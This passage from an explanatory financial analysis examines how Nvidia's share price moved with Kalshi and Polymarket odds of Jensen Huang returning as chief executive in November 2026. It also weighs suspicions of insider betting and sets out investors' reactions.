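The jump on November 23 can be used to estimate roughly how much the share price moved with the odds of Huang's return. Just before the announcement, Kalshi's contract on Huang as next chief executive cost about 17 cents. The news raised it to a dollar, a rise of 83 points, and the shares gained about $39.50 that day, or about 48 cents a share for each percentage point. In the week of the refusal, the same contract fell from 18% to about 11%. At 48 cents a point, that seven-point fall would account for a little over $3, about a tenth of the $31.

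This calculation probably overstates what a point was worth, because it treats Huang's return as the only reason for the November 23 jump. A more serious weakness is that Nvidia's shareholders may not have agreed with Kalshi bettors. If large shareholders had privately thought on November 16 that Huang had an even chance of returning, the refusal would have lowered the share price much more. But nothing public suggests that they were so hopeful.

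Investors had other reasons to sell. The S&P 500 fell for seven trading days in a row, and its loss in the week of November 16 was one of its worst since the 2008 financial crisis, the Associated Press reported. Shares in Caterpillar, which sells equipment for building data centers, fell 15% that week. Investors were worried about the debt behind the AI boom and about tougher regulation after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, according to *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026), a Reuters market report carried by The Straits Times.

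Some of the worry concerned Nvidia's customers. Patience pointed out that Kress had tied next year's growth partly to whether customers could raise money. One customer, the data center company Nscale, had just told regulators that it must find more funds to meet its 2027 obligations. On Thursday California also asked about possible chip exports to China. Huang was the industry's best-known salesman, so his absence may have made all of this more frightening, but his return would not itself have provided the money Nscale needed.

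### Was Huang worth a trillion dollars?

The size of Nvidia's jump on November 23 is well established. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026) also puts it at 31.48%. Reuters called it Nvidia's best day in percentage terms since May 2003, and Phillips's *Nvidia Just Had Its Best Day Since 2003 on Jensen Huang's Return* (2026) ranked it third-best since at least 1999. In dollars, it was the largest one-day gain by any stock in US history, at nearly $950 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Short sellers get smoked as Nvidia tallies biggest one-day gain* (2026). Multiplying the gain per share by Ehsan's count of about 24.15 billion shares gives almost the same amount.

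Hong (2026), in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*, treated that gain as the value investors placed on Huang. The announcement came before the market opened and the shares jumped at once, so the news certainly caused much of the gain. Some of the rest might have happened anyway. Stock futures already pointed to an end to the market's losing streak before the announcement, and an index of semiconductor companies rose 14% that day. Subtracting 14 points from Nvidia's gain leaves about 17.5%, or some $530 billion, but this removes too much because Huang's return was also a reason to buy other chip companies. A fair estimate of the effect on Nvidia lies between $530 billion and the full gain, probably nearer the full gain.

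The rise in Nvidia's share price still doesn't equal Huang's value to the company, because other factors could have contributed. MarketWatch reported that investors who had bet on a fall were on course to lose more than $12 billion, and when such investors buy shares to limit their losses, they push the price up further. Shareholders also learned from the announcement that the government had assured the board about Huang and that the president was on Nvidia's side, which would be valuable under any chief executive.

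The resignation had a much smaller immediate effect. The shares were down about 5% on the morning of November 12, a loss of roughly $210 billion. Investors had already sold heavily that week, and some may have expected a good successor, then lost hope. The shares closed at $165.05 on November 23, almost exactly where they had been on the morning Huang left and still below their level before the scandal. They had closed at a record $239.24 on October 6, so much of Nvidia's decline was unrelated to his job.

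### How wrong were the bettors?

Grigera Naón called the low odds of a return a miss for the prediction markets. An event with odds of 11% should happen about one time in nine, so a single surprise proves little. But traders had been surprised twice. On November 9, Polymarket traders gave Huang a 16% chance of leaving by year-end, and he was out three days later. They then gave him about an 11% chance of returning by year-end. Multiplying those odds gives the whole sequence less than a 2% chance. The calculation is a little unfair, because nobody would be checking the odds if Huang had kept his job, but it does suggest that traders underestimated how quickly a board might act.

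Traders also thought it unlikely that Trump would intervene. On Kalshi, they put the chance that he would publicly call for Huang's reinstatement before December at 20%. He did so on Truth Social on Sunday night. Even then, Polymarket's odds that Huang would be the next chief executive had reached only about 19% by early Monday, although the directors had already chosen him.

### Bets placed before the announcement

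Several people made a lot of money on those long odds, which raised suspicions that they had been tipped off. The Wall Street Journal reported that Bubblemaps, a firm that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, had found two "suspicious clusters" of Polymarket accounts that made more than $340,000. The accounts bet only on Nvidia, and began within minutes of receiving money. Five received it on November 16 and eleven on November 23, hours before the announcement. One account started betting soon after 2 a.m. that day, spent nearly $2,700 and made about $47,000, Verbalaitis wrote.

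Trump's public call for Huang's return the night before could explain the striking timing of the second group. Anyone who took the president seriously could have opened an account and bought contracts at 3 cents. A leak of the board's decision is an even less likely explanation for the first group, because the directors refused Huang the day after those accounts received their money. Their owners could have known about the lobbying, but so could anyone who had read about the war room. Bubblemaps grouped the accounts by their trading patterns, not by payments between them, and could not identify the owners.

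Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called for an investigation on November 24. Raw Story's *'Time to shut them down'* (2026) describes an account the group singled out, which had been idle for almost a year before betting about $18,000 that Nvidia would not announce a successor by year-end. It cashed out for more than $128,000. The bet did not depend on Huang's return, since it would also have paid if the search had dragged on. The group's co-president, Robert Weissman, wants prediction markets shut down, but he conceded that there was "no way to know" whether anyone had used inside information.

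Shalev went further about the Sunday purchases on Kalshi, arguing that only people around Trump or the board could have known that day. The timing is suspicious, since Bloomberg's sources say the directors decided on Sunday afternoon. But someone can buy a 13-cent contract without inside knowledge. Between Friday and Monday morning, buyers put about $517,000 into the Huang contract, and its price rose only from about 11 cents to 17. If many of them had been certain of the outcome, they would have had good reason to keep buying until the price was far higher. The regulators could settle the matter by finding out who owned the accounts. Until then, the timing of the profitable bets is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't show that the buyers had inside knowledge.

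A claim spread on X that somebody had made $312 million on Nvidia just before the announcement, but the trade may never have happened. Firms that track market data found no sign of it, according to Raw Story's *Who made a 9,000 percent killing on Nvidia?* (2026).

Edwin Dorsey, 28, the best-known winner, has come forward. He made $927,000 on Kalshi by betting that Nvidia would rehire Huang, according to CBS News' *Kalshi trader won $927,000 predicting Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Kalshi trader ‘Kenobi’ makes nearly $2 million, scores $928K from Nvidia bet* (2026) reports that he used to work at a hedge fund and has won nearly $2 million on the exchange in total. He is starting a newsletter about prediction markets, and TheFutureParty's *Kalshi’s Kenobi Reveals Himself* (2026) suggests he may be the markets' first mainstream influencer. He could have won that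 much on the Nvidia bet without a tip. At 13 cents a contract, he would have needed to stake about $139,000, a sensible gamble for a professional who thinks the real chance is one in four. Dorsey has since bet that Huang will keep the job.

### What investors expected

Wall Street's experts were no more accurate than the bettors. Dan Ives wrote on X that "any talk of a damaged Jensen coming back to Nvidia is ridiculous". He thought the scandal had destroyed the rock-star persona that made Huang valuable. Patience, a technology analyst, argued the day after the refusal that Nvidia and the rest of the industry might be better off without Huang's leather-jacket image and the cult around it.

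Fund managers were mostly relieved by the reinstatement. Glen Smith of GDS Wealth Management told Xinhua that it removed "a key level of uncertainty" from AI investments. Andrew Slimmon of Morgan Stanley Investment Management thought the rebound would continue. Thomas Martin of Globalt Investments called Huang "uniquely important" to Nvidia, but cautioned that only one of the market's problems had gone away.

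These are the views of people who manage money, and they may differ a great deal from what most Americans thought. Neither the odds nor the petition measures public opinion, because bettors and signers chose to take part. Finding out whether the public wanted Huang back would require a poll of a representative sample.

Martin's caution held up well. By December 7, CBS News was reporting that Nvidia's share price was sagging as Congress scrutinised its chief executive.
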